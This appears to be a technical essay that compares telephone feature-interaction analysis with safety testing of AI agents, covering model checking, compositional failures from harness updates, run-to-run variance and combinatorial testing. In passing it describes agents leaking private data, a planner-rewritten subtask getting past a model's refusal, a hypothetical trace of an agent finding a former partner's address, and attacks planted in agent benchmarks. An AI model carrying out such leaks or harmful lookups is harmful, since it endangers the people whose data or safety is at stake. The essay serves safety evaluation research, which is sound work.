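
With screening alone, a search from the idle state reaches five states. "Routing to C" and "talking to C" are not among them, so φ2 holds in every run, however long. With forwarding alone, φ1 holds. With both features, the search reaches all seven states and returns this trace:

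1. The system is idle, and A dials B.
2. The exchange checks B's number. B isn't on the list, so the call proceeds.
3. The exchange routes the call to B. B is busy, so forwarding changes the destination to C.
4. The exchange routes the call to C, and C is free.
5. A is talking to C, which violates φ2.

An engineer can see from the trace that φ2 failed because the destination changed after the check. An obvious repair is to send forwarded calls back to be checked, so that the system goes from "routing to B" to "checking C" and then to idle. If the engineer runs the search again, φ2 holds, but φ1 fails because a caller who found B busy and C free did not get through. The analysis can show that the two properties conflict in this situation, but a person has to decide which should take priority.

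Au and Atlee handle the case by distinguishing two kinds of connection. Forwarding creates a physical connection from A to B and another from B to C, which together form a logical connection from A to C. Screening assumes that

for every x, if A has a logical connection to x, then screening has checked x

Screening has checked B but not C, so the assumption is false. As with Bob and Carol, the property works because it concerns the people who end up connected.

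### Too many states

The model has seven states because it follows one caller. Ten callers acting independently would give it 7¹⁰ states, about 282 million, because every combination of their states is a separate state of the whole system. Researchers call this growth "state explosion".

Au and Atlee's model had about 200 transitions with three-way calling alone, 1,000 with call waiting alone, and more than 5,000 when one person had three-way calling and another had call waiting. It grew this much because the features had little to do with each other. Either person could act at any time, so the search had to go through every possible order of their actions.

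Symmetry can greatly reduce the number of states. If the ten callers are interchangeable, only the number of callers in each state matters, and 282 million states shrink to 8,008. Calder and Miller used symmetry and other reductions to check telephone features two at a time in *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties* (2006). The number of properties to check also grew rapidly, so they wrote scripts to run the analysis, which they describe as more extensive than others in the field. In the earlier review by Calder and colleagues, only one of the ten methods that combined properties with behavior used full model checking. The others restricted the search, simulated selected runs, tried random tests or had no automated reasoning.

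Engineers can also leave detail out of a model, but this may cause both false alarms and missed interactions. Au and Atlee left out how long things take. Their search therefore included runs in which people performed an implausible number of actions before a short timeout. It also couldn't find an interaction between automatic callback, which redials a busy number once it is free, and automatic recall, which returns the last call received. With both features, two people can repeatedly call each other at the same moment and each find the other busy.

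### Features that contradict the base service

In ordinary logic, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion. If a set of statements Γ implies p, then Γ together with any new statement q still implies p:

if Γ ⊢ p, then Γ ∪ {q} ⊢ p

Telephone features, by contrast, change what is true of the base service. In the base service, a caller who dials a busy line hears a busy tone. Forwarding on busy makes that statement false, so it is a non-monotonic addition. If an engineer simply adds the forwarding rule to the base rules, the rules contradict each other, and in ordinary logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

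Calder and colleagues consider this problem fundamental to adding features. They credit Hugo Velthuijsen with describing it first and proposing non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Most researchers kept ordinary logic and worked around the problem with special techniques. In the seven-state model, for example, a feature can replace a transition of the base service.

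Robert Hall proposed a more systematic solution. A feature's description usually includes much of the base service, because the feature can't run without it. Software that compares two complete descriptions therefore reports many conflicts that don't matter. For example, a description of three-way calling may include the ordinary busy tone, which forwarding on busy contradicts, but this isn't a fault in either feature. Hall divides each description into a foreground, the behavior that the feature adds or changes, and a background, the base behavior around it. A clash between one feature's foreground and another's background is usually an intended effect of the first feature, so it can be filtered out. Call waiting and forwarding on busy both have foreground rules for a busy line, so their conflict is still reported.

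According to Calder and colleagues, this distinction let Hall rule out many spurious interactions and helped explain why they appeared. But the results depend on what the designer treats as background. Carol's call blocking relies on the base service to deliver the caller's address, which Bob's forwarding overwrites. If the designer of call blocking treats address delivery as background, the method could dismiss a real interaction.

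Tools can also have a non-monotonic effect on a language model, since a model that refuses a request in chat may no longer refuse it when a developer adds a tool.

### Discarding unlikely pairs first

In *What Use are Formal Design and Analysis Methods to Telecommunications Services?*, Calder (1998) writes that formal modeling is very time-consuming and that the right level of detail is very hard to find. Many researchers therefore use filtering, in which a quick check discards the pairs of features that are unlikely to interact, leaving fewer for the slower analysis. Calder and colleagues found little agreement among software engineering approaches in general, but filtering seemed to be the preferred framework. Many researchers accepted that automated methods were suitable only for directing a thorough manual analysis.

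The safest filter uses a condition that every interaction must meet. *Formal criteria for feature interactions in telecommunications systems* describes one that is necessary but not sufficient and that software can check mechanically. The software flags every potentially critical spot, including some harmless ones, and people examine what it flags. A simple condition might be that both features respond to the same event, or that one changes data the other reads. This filter would flag screening and forwarding, because screening reads the destination and forwarding changes it.

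Filtering out feature pairs by intuition can discard some that interact. Distinctive ringing can defeat screening of outgoing calls, even though the two look unrelated because one changes how a phone rings and the other checks numbers. Distinctive ringing gives a line several numbers, each with its own ring, so a caller who has blocked one of them can still reach the same phone through another. This pair is on the Bellcore list and is one of the four that Au and Atlee's general signs didn't reveal.

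Filtering also saves little work if most pairs interact. Among the common telephone features that Griffeth examined, even a perfect filter could have removed only eight of the 28 pairs. Filtering may help even less with agents, because the planner, memory and tools all add text that the same model reads. A filter that looks for shared data would therefore keep almost every pair. The filter could be more useful for tools that work outside the model's context, such as one program that writes to a folder and another that publishes from it.

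### Two contests and a telephone server

Researchers compared their methods in two public contests. For the first, organizers published ten features on February 15, 1998, and gave contestants five months to find the interactions. They then released two more features and allowed about two weeks to analyze them together with the original ten. This second phase raised the number of pairs from 45 to 66 and resembled the problem of a telephone company that has to fit new features into an existing system quickly. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (Griffeth, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2000) reports six entries.

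The contest covered only a small part of that problem. According to *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000), contestants had to use automated tools to search feature requirements for interactions between pairs of features. A tool could therefore do well without handling mistakes in the finished software or interactions that need three features. The organizers of the Second Feature Interaction Contest, held in 2000, encouraged contestants to look for three-way interactions as well and hoped to catalog what the tools found.

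The best-known industrial application was to PathStar, a server that Lucent built for telephone and data traffic. *Automating Software Feature Verification* (Holzmann and Smith, 2000) describes how a significant part of its call-processing software was checked. The checking system, FeaVer, kept a database of feature requirements and the latest result for each. An engineer could start a check from a web browser, and a model checker ran in the background. When it found a violation, FeaVer showed the messages exchanged or a detailed trace through the program's source code. Results from formal methods often apply only to a separate description that may differ from the product, and the source code trace addresses this weakness.

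PathStar was still a favorable case. *Software Model Checking in Practice*, a 2002 paper, notes that the PathStar analysis and several comparable projects each covered at most a few thousand lines of code. It compares them to unit testing, in which engineers examine one small, well-defined component. The paper also reports on a much larger Lucent program for mobile calls, so analysis was not always limited to code that small.

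Calder and colleagues call the PathStar work an exception. Most studies of formal methods included few experiments, and these used interactions that researchers already knew about. On the pessimistic view, they write, "the problem is still unresolved and we have failed thus far". Calder made a similar complaint in 1998, when there was little evidence that formal methods uncovered unknown interactions.

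Tests on known interactions probably make a method look better than it is. An engineer who knows that forwarding will change the destination will include the destination in the model, but one who doesn't know might leave it out as irrelevant. The contests provide some counterevidence, since Calder and colleagues report that contestants found unexpected interactions. They also think formal methods greatly improved understanding of the problem, particularly by exposing non-monotonicity and forcing engineers to state their assumptions. Companies were reluctant to discuss their methods, so industrial use may have been wider than the literature suggests.

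Later work extended the techniques but did not settle the question. A model checker often returns one counterexample at a time, and several may show the same interaction. In a thesis on safety features in cars, Juarez sorted counterexamples into classes so that a limited set could represent every different interaction. The method worked on a set of car features that Juarez had modeled for the purpose. In 2014, the organizers of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science meetings, were still asking whether any general principles for handling interactions apply across fields.

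### The calendar agent in Alloy

The same kind of analysis can check an agent's harness. Doshi and colleagues tried it on their calendar assistant, after deriving rules for the assistant about private information and notifications. They used Alloy, a logic-based language for describing systems, which comes with a program that searches for runs with a given property.

Their model contains execution steps, tools and messages. Each message has labels for its confidentiality and integrity, and each tool has rules about what it may receive. A condition named private_leak is true when private data reach a tool that isn't authorized to have them. The search then asks:

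Is there a run of at most k steps in which private_leak is true?

Without the safety policies, Alloy quickly found such runs, including one in which private data ended up in an email to an outsider. With the policies, it found none. The policies could require user confirmation of a step or an explicit decision to release the data before anything private went to an untrusted destination.

Doshi and colleagues also checked that the policies didn't block every email. The assistant could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants without a leak.

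They conclude that violations cannot occur with the given tools, but a bounded search shows only that none occurs within k steps, and they don't state k. This limit may not matter much for this assistant, because the leak in their example takes only a few tool calls. It would matter more for an agent with memory, which might save a private detail in one session and reveal it many steps later.

The analysis also assumes the labels are correct. If a running assistant wrongly labeled "I have to be at the clinic at noon" as public, it could leak the appointment in the email without breaking any rule. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the component that would intercept real tool calls, so their result applies only to the design.

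### Longer plans and translated rules

The calendar assistant is a small example, with three tools and one job. Dantas and colleagues surveyed agent verification and found that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies they covered used model checking on realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions. The number of states grows with the length of the plan and the variety of actions, just as it grew with the number of telephone features.

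Agents with a fixed workflow are easier to check. The survey describes AgentProof, a tool that extracts a graph of an agent's possible steps from its code and checks the graph against rules. It took less than a second on graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. Among 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human approval, problems a developer could find before anyone used the agent. But this method requires the whole graph in advance, and many agents choose their next step only after reading the result of the last one. Even a complete check of the graph reveals little about what happens inside a node labeled "let the model choose a tool."

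Translating the rules into logic is also difficult. Developers write most safety rules in ordinary language, and language models can translate them into formulas that a checker accepts but that have the wrong meaning. In the planning benchmark mentioned earlier, models usually lost the intended meaning, even though 96.1% of GPT-4o's descriptions were formally valid. Dantas and colleagues report a similar gap for temporal logic, where the leading models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time but often miss the intended property.

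A small mistake can reverse a rule. Take the requirement that the calendar assistant send an email directly after each update. With X for "at the next step", the correct formula is

G (update → X email)

A translator might instead produce

G (X email → update)

which means that every email directly follows an update. Both formulas are valid. But an assistant that moves meetings and never sends an email satisfies the second one, because a rule about emails can't be broken where there are none. The checker would correctly report no violation, and the developer would have false assurance. Asking the checker for an example of a run that satisfies the formula could expose the mistake, since the example might show a meeting moving with no notice to anyone.

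The translation figures are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4o is an old model, the figures come from a single benchmark, and Dantas and colleagues give this evidence their lowest grade for certainty. Newer models probably translate more accurately. Developers still have to check separately that each formula matches the meaning of its rule, because a valid formula may not.

### The language model as an unpredictable part

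The Alloy analysis of the calendar assistant covers the rules around the language model but not the model itself. This is partly a strength. If the harness enforces the rules on every tool call, the assistant can't send data labeled private to the wrong person, even when the model is confused or someone has manipulated it.

A refusal depends on that judgment. In the telephone model, screening always moves the system from "checking C" to "idle". A harmful request has no such fixed transition, because the language model may refuse it or carry it out. One option is to include both possibilities in the analysis. The survey by Dantas and colleagues describes AgentVerify, which places the language model inside a state machine as a nondeterministic component, so the checker has to cover any output the language model might give.

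Suppose a developer models the agent that receives a request to find a former partner's address in this way. The checker would return a trace like this:

1. The user asks for the address and explains the plan to turn up unannounced.
2. The planner accepts the request and writes the subtask "Find the current home address."
3. The executing model accepts the subtask and calls the search tool.
4. The user receives the address.

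The checker returns this trace whether the executing model refuses such subtasks 1% or 99% of the time, because it tests only whether the run is possible. It therefore can't show that a planner has made refusals rarer, which is the kind of interaction Ding and colleagues measured.

Analysis can identify the harms that only a refusal prevents. If the developer removes address searches from the agent's tools, the trace disappears, and preventing this harm no longer depends on the model refusing. If the agent needs those searches for legitimate work, the trace remains, and the developer needs to know how often it would occur. Probabilistic model checking can calculate this from the probability of each transition, but someone first has to measure those probabilities in the assembled agent.

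## How can a test show that the combination, and not one part, is at fault?

When an agent breaks a safety rule after its developers add a memory and a tool, the cause may be the memory, the tool or the combination. The agent may also have broken the rule by chance, because a model can act differently on the same input. To tell these causes apart, researchers run the agent with different parts switched on and compare the results.

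Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, for agents whose harnesses change over time. After finishing a task, such an agent may save a lesson in memory, rewrite part of its prompt, or add a skill or tool. A developer can check each update before accepting it, but updates accepted months apart still end up in the same harness.

Their example is an agent with a rule that anyone in an authorized group may use the bank accounts in its memory. One update to the prompt adds a person to the group, and another update adds an account to memory. The person can use the account only after both updates, because the first alone leaves the account unavailable and the second alone leaves the person unauthorized.

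Whether this is a failure depends on what people wanted, as in Zave's puzzles about call forwarding. The owner may have meant to authorize the person only for the accounts known at the time, or for future accounts too. The test therefore needs a separate property, such as "this person never gets access to this account".

### Four runs for each pair of updates

For each user request and pair of updates, Zhang and colleagues ran a panel of four configurations:

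- 00: neither update
- 10: only the first update
- 01: only the second update
- 11: both updates

The request, the model and the rest of the harness stayed the same across configurations. A panel was eligible only if the agent was safe without the updates and with each one alone, and still did the user's task with each one alone. This rule excludes updates that are unsafe on their own or that keep the agent from doing the task. An eligible panel counted as a compositional failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and the record of the run linked the violation to the presence of both.

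This applies the φ1 and φ2 test to one request at a time. Nobody designed the updates to cause harm. The researchers fixed the set of panels before seeing the joint results, so they couldn't favor pairs that failed.

| Benchmark | Panels | Eligible | Failed with both updates | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.01% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.18% |
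| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.53% |

The three rates come from very different tests. On AgentDojo, the requests were 60 versions of one banking task, calculating a refund. Every panel paired the same new tool with either one memory update or one of nine prompt updates, so a single badly designed tool could account for all 22 failures. On Agent Security Bench, agents in ten roles, such as finance and medicine, did 47 ordinary tasks. Each agent received a new tool that none of the tasks required and that could do damage, for instance by changing credentials or shutting down a system.

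Agent-SafetyBench provides little evidence, because two failures in 11 panels are compatible with a true failure rate from about 2% to 52%. All three tests also used the same base model, Qwen3-32B, and other models may react differently to the same updates. Zhang and colleagues don't present the rates as estimates of how common such failures are in deployed agents.

### Eight runs for three updates

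Some failures may occur only when three updates are combined. If the agent in the bank example could only look at accounts, a third update might add a tool for sending money. The person could then empty the account only if the authorization, the account and the tool were all present.

To find failures caused by the combination of three updates, Zhang and colleagues tested each set of three in eight configurations: no updates, each update alone, each pair, and all three. A set was eligible only if the agent was safe and useful in the first seven. With all three updates, 15 of 138 eligible sets failed on AgentDojo (10.87%) and 3 of 578 failed on Agent Security Bench (0.52%). They left out Agent-SafetyBench, which had only nine eligible sets.

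If these 18 failures are real three-way interactions, a developer who tested every pair would have missed them. But a pair that fails only some of the time could also look like a three-way failure. Suppose two updates together cause a violation in 20% of runs. A single test of that pair will miss the violation 80% of the time, and if the violation then appears in the run with all three updates, the third update will seem to be necessary.

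*MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a self-improving system for detecting fake medical images that accepted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. Afterward it recognized 94% of real images but only 72% of fake ones. It had previously been better at recognizing the fake ones, and ten more rounds of self-improvement didn't restore that balance. Testing every combination of the seven changes to find the one responsible would take 2⁷ = 128 configurations.

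### Failures by chance

The four-way panel can report a compositional failure even when the updates don't affect each other. Suppose the agent breaks a safety rule with probability p in every run, whichever updates are present, and the runs are independent. A panel passes the first three checks with probability (1 − p)³. The chance that the fourth run then fails is

Pr(11 fails | 00, 10 and 01 are safe) = p(1 − p)³ / (1 − p)³ = p

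The eligibility rule therefore doesn't remove chance failures. If the researchers ran each configuration once, an agent that randomly broke a rule in one run out of 65 would produce the 1.53% rate on Agent Security Bench without any interaction. The 14.01% rate on AgentDojo would require a random failure in one run out of seven. The eight-way panel has the same weakness, because seven safe runs don't change the probability that the eighth fails.

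In practice, p varies between requests. Requiring three safe runs selects for requests with a lower p, so chance alone would produce a joint failure rate somewhat below the average p but above zero.

Random failures in 1.53% of runs seem plausible. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful prompts, running each with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses words). A judge model labeled every response as refusing, partly complying or complying. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the model in the panels, an average of 3.3% of the responses to a prompt got a different label from that prompt's most common one at the lowest temperature, and 5.5% did at the highest. Some of this variation came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical responses from other models. The prompts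 were also openly harmful, whereas the requests in the panels were ordinary.

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much newer models vary on ordinary office requests, giving each model five attempts at each of 110 tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe at least once on 51.8% of the tasks but safe all five times on only 9.1%. So on 42.7% of the tasks, the same agent with the same request was sometimes safe and sometimes not. Four attempts at one of these tasks, arranged as a panel, could look like a compositional failure even though nothing in the harness had changed. GPT-6 Astra was steadier and was safe all five times on 72.7% of the tasks. The tasks were chosen because another model often failed them, so everyday work would probably show less variation.

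Setting the temperature to zero doesn't eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran Qwen3-32B, the same model as in the panels, ten times on 500 programming tasks. At temperature zero in one harness, the share of tasks it solved ranged from 19.8 to 25.2%. In one task, two runs began with 93 identical tokens (pieces of text), then diverged over a minor choice of words. The agent went on to search different places in the code, and only one of the runs succeeded. An agent can also choose the same tools but give them different arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an average similarity between repeated runs of 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for their arguments.

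The panel study may show the same variation. In every eligible panel, the agent had completed the user's task with each update alone. When the researchers later ran these panels with both updates and a monitor for risky combinations, the agent completed the task in 59.2% of them on AgentDojo and 63.3% on Agent Security Bench. The monitor or an interaction between the updates may explain part of this drop, but some of it may also occur because the agent completes certain tasks only some of the time.

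### What the execution traces can rule out

Zhang and colleagues counted unsafe labels, but before accepting a case they also inspected the execution traces, including the agent's tool calls, the arguments and the resulting changes to the environment. This can filter out an automatic judge's mistakes and violations unrelated to the updates.

In the bank example, a trace of one run with both updates could be enough to show that the combination is at fault. If the agent gives the new person access to the new account, it must have used both updates, because one makes the account available to the agent and the other creates the permission. Neither update alone could produce this violation, however many times the test was repeated.

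A trace is weaker evidence when one update makes the violation possible and the other only makes it more likely. On Agent Security Bench, an agent needs only the new tool to make the dangerous call. A trace may show that the agent read a new memory shortly before the call, but the agent might have made the call without the memory. Of the three runs that made a panel eligible, only the tool-only run could have contained that call, so the comparison depends on a single safe run.

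Zhang and colleagues don't mention repeated runs, random seeds or temperature in the paper or its appendices. They also don't say whether they reran the tool-only configuration for every panel. On AgentDojo, ten panels share each request and the same tool, so if the researchers reused one tool-only run, a single chance result could have helped make all ten eligible.

The excluded panels could help settle whether chance explains the 22 failures. If every run on AgentDojo failed at random 14.01% of the time, about 218 of the 600 panels would have dropped out because of an unsafe run. 443 panels dropped out, but that includes panels where an update spoiled the task, and the paper doesn't separate the two reasons. If the agent rarely broke a rule with one update or none, chance would be a poor explanation for the failures. As published, the AgentDojo result is reasonable evidence of interaction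 in one banking scenario. The Agent Security Bench result depends almost entirely on the traces, none of which the paper describes in detail.

### Separating interaction from chance

Repeated runs replace the single outcome in each configuration with a failure rate. Let f00, f10, f01 and f11 be the four rates. The interaction is then a difference in differences:

I = (f11 − f01) − (f10 − f00)

The first bracket is the number of percentage points the first update adds when the second update is present, and the second bracket is the number it adds when the second update is absent. If the brackets are equal, the first update does the same damage with or without the second update.

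Consider two invented agents, each with a memory update and a tool update:

| Updates present | Agent A fails | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| Memory only | 5% | 3% |
| Tool only | 9% | 4% |
| Both | 12% | 12% |

For agent A, I = (12 − 9) − (5 − 2) = 0. Each update makes the agent somewhat less safe, and their effects add up. For agent B, I = (12 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 7 percentage points, which is most of its 12% failure rate with both updates. A panel with one run per configuration would give an expected failure rate of 12% for both agents.

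Estimating I precisely takes many runs. With 100 runs per configuration, the standard error of I for agent B is about 4.4 points, so a result of 7 could easily be due to chance. With 400 runs per configuration, or 1,600 in all, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and the same result would be fairly clear evidence of an interaction.

Researchers could reduce the number of runs by using single runs as a first screen and repeating only the panels that failed. For the 19 panels that failed on Agent Security Bench, 20 new runs of each of the four configurations would take 1,520 runs. If the original failures came from a uniform random rate of 1.53%, the 380 new runs with both updates should contain about six violations. Real interactions should produce many more violations in those runs and few in the other configurations. Researchers would have to exclude the original runs from the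 count, because they used those runs to select the panels.

The formula can mislead when failure rates are high. Suppose the agent never fails without the updates, each update alone causes failures in 60% of runs, and the two act independently. With both, the agent fails in 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% of runs. Because a failure rate can't exceed 100%, the formula gives −36 points even though neither update affects the other. At low rates like those of agents A and B, this distortion is tiny.

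### Who is to blame for a bad caption?

A developer can measure an interaction well and still not know which part to repair. In the caption system that Kästner and colleagues discuss, all three models contributed to the error of putting a blender on the cake, and correcting the list of objects made the teddy bear's caption worse.

These examples come from *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), which tested repairs before anyone built them. Paid workers corrected one model's output by hand, for example by removing objects that weren't in the picture or picking the best of the ten top-ranked captions. The corrected output then went through the rest of the system, and people rated the new captions. The table shows the results for 1,000 images.

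| Output corrected by people | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Object and activity detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Caption ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the ranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to be the best part to improve. The ranker comes last, so a better choice there can make up for earlier mistakes, as long as at least one of the candidate captions is good. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that the ranker caused most of the bad captions.

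The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, and correcting everything gained 29.1, so on average the repairs interacted only slightly. But corrections did harm on some individual images, and some kinds of correction didn't help at all. When workers corrected only the detector's activity words, such as "holding", the share of satisfactory captions went from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference of seven images that could be noise in the ratings. Nushi and colleagues found that the language model often couldn't form a sensible sentence from the corrected words and wrote captions like "A woman holding an office", which probably explains the lack of improvement. They concluded that a better detector would also need a better language model.

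The paper also points out that detecting this kind of entanglement requires testing combinations of repairs. Its table covers five of the eight possible combinations of the three models but omits the pairs, so it can't show which two models depend on each other most.

### Repairing an agent by retraining its model

In the bank example, retraining the model to refuse more often after the failed safety test would probably be the wrong repair, because the model followed a rule that the harness gave it. Training it to distrust newly remembered accounts could also make it refuse people who are entitled to use them. Changing the rule so that each authorization names specific accounts would solve the problem without changing the model.

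Parts of the harness that developers adjusted to the old model can also stop working well after retraining. A prompt that pushes an overcautious model to use its tools may make a less cautious one use them too readily. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one machine-learning model can make a larger system worse, even after engineers retrain the models that use its output. Their experiments included a system for detecting cars and pedestrians.

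Retraining a model also creates a new combination of model and harness, and safety depends on the combination. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of four harnesses and five models on 328 cases in which an attacker had planted harmful instructions. No harness was safest with every model. OpenClaw had the lowest rate of unsafe behavior with three models, and Hermes had the lowest with the other two. Each combination ran each case only once, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

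Developers can check such a repair with the four-way panel by comparing the old and retrained models, each with both updates and with neither. Suppose the old model fails in 2% of runs without the updates and 12% with them, while the retrained model fails in 6% either way. Retraining has removed the interaction and halved the failure rate for agents with both updates, but tripled it for agents with neither. A developer who reran only the combination that had failed would see the improvement and miss the higher failure rate without the updates.

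## How many combinations have to be tested?

Zhang and colleagues used four configurations to test each pair of updates. An agent with ten parts that a developer can switch on or off has 45 pairs of parts, so this method would need 180 configurations. Testing every possible version of the agent would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. Combinatorial testing can cover every pair of settings for this agent with six well-chosen configurations, because each one tests many pairs at once.

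A t-way interaction is an effect that appears only when t particular settings occur together. A covering array of strength t is a small set of configurations in which every combination of any t settings appears at least once.

### Five configurations instead of sixteen

Suppose an agent has a planner, a memory, a file tool and an email tool, each either on (1) or off (0). There are 16 possible configurations, but these five contain every pair of settings:

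| Configuration | Planner | Memory | File tool | Email tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the planner and the memory, for example, both are off in A, only the memory is on in B, only the planner is on in C, and both are on in D and E. The other five pairs of components also appear in all four on/off combinations.

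Four configurations would not be enough. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the known formula for on-off components. The smallest array that covers all pairs of k components has N rows, where N is the smallest number such that

k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Four rows are enough for 3 components, five rows for 4, six rows for 10, and ten rows for 126.

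The five-row array can reveal a failure but not locate its cause, because no component is ever on alone. Configurations B, D and E will fail whether the memory makes the agent unsafe by itself or only alongside other parts. The φ1 and φ2 test requires knowing that each feature works without the other, and this array can't establish that. If only E fails, the cause is even more ambiguous. The planner, memory and file tool may be dangerous together, or the planner may be dangerous only when the agent has no email tool for asking the user a question.

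Swapping every 0 and 1 gives another array that covers all pairs: 1111, 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. This array does run each component alone, in the last four configurations. If those four are safe and 1111 fails, the developer knows that the components interact, but the cause could be any of the six pairs, any of the four sets of three, or all four together.

Follow-up tests can narrow down which combination caused a failure. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes ruling out every combination of settings that also occurs in a passing test, but warns that many possible causes usually remain. This method is less reliable for agents, because a combination that causes failures in 5% of runs will pass most tests.

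Covering larger combinations takes more rows. Eight configurations cover every combination of three settings in the four-component agent, and the NIST guide gives an array of 13 that does the same for ten components. In general, the number of rows grows in proportion to

vᵗ log n

for n components with v settings each. Adding components is therefore cheap, while adding settings or raising t is expensive. One of the guide's examples is telephone software with three types of call, three ways of billing, three kinds of access and three billing servers. It has 81 configurations, and nine are enough to cover every pair.

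### How many conditions a software fault needs

Testing pairs works well only if most failures need no more than two settings at once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analyzed 329 error reports from a system that NASA was developing to collect and store scientific data. They counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. For instance, if a microwave oven fails when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two. They compared the results with those of earlier studies of medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server.

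The NIST guide later listed these figures alongside those for network security software and TCAS, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The table shows the percentage of faults that needed at most the given number of conditions.

| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
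| Browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| TCAS | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

No fault needed more than six conditions to trigger it. Testing pairs of conditions would have exposed nearly all the medical device faults but only about half of those in TCAS, where researchers had planted the errors.

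A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research adds faults from MySQL, Apache and the operating system NeoKylin, again with none involving more than six interacting variables. Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (2016), likewise knew of no reported failure that involved more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance, but notes that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that, in eight open-source projects, the share of combinations a set of tests covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

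The counts include only faults that someone noticed and described in enough detail. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls contained the necessary information. A fault that needs eight unusual conditions would seldom occur, and an engineer who saw it might never identify all eight. Ordinary testing also removes the simple faults first, so those that remain may need more conditions than the percentages suggest.

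Remote Agent, an early autonomous expert system that planned spacecraft operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, was a partial exception. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo report that testing all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of two classes of bugs in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

### Why language models may not follow the pattern

The structure of ordinary programs helps explain the small numbers. A program fails when it reaches faulty code, and the conditions that lead there are usually simple. The NIST guide reports 7,685 points in aircraft software where the program chooses between branches. About 74% of them depend on one variable and 94% on at most two. A language model has no such branches for each decision, and any word in its context can affect what it writes next.

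Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo attached two conditions to their argument for testing small combinations. The software's behavior must not depend on complex sequences of events, and each variable must have a small set of distinct values. Agents don't meet the first condition because they act in steps, and a tool result may matter only because of something the model read earlier. They don't meet the second because their most important inputs are passages of text, which can't be reduced to a small set of values.

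For a variable such as pressure, engineers can divide the values into classes, such as below 10 and above 10, and test one value from each. Nobody knows how to divide wordings into classes so that a model responds the same way to every wording in a class. *ASTRAL* (2025) proposes a partial solution for testing chat models. It classifies unsafe prompts by topic, writing style and persuasion technique, then uses combinatorial testing to select a varied sample. This can ensure that a test set includes slang and misspellings, but a model may still refuse one slang prompt and comply with another.

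The settings of an agent have the same problem. "Planner on" counts as one setting, but the planner writes new text for every request. Ding and colleagues found that this text can be enough to weaken a refusal. A covering array can ensure that the planner is tested with each tool, but not that it produces the wording that defeats a refusal.

Some learned systems seem fairly predictable from small combinations. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, tested image and text classifiers on altered inputs, such as pictures that were both blurred and dark. They trained a second model on results for one or two alterations at a time, and it predicted results for three or four with an overall error below 7%. They also explain a simpler check. If a classifier is right 90% of the time with one alteration and 80% with another, and the two act independently, it should be right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%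 of the time with both. A different result means they interact. But the alterations had fixed levels of severity, which makes them much more like telephone settings than a conversation.

The most complete test of agent components measured performance instead of safety. *More Is Not Always Better* (Ming Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (the model evaluating its own work). When an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered research questions, the sum of the components' separate effects explained 92% of the variation in average scores. Including interactions between pairs of components made predictions for held-out combinations worse.

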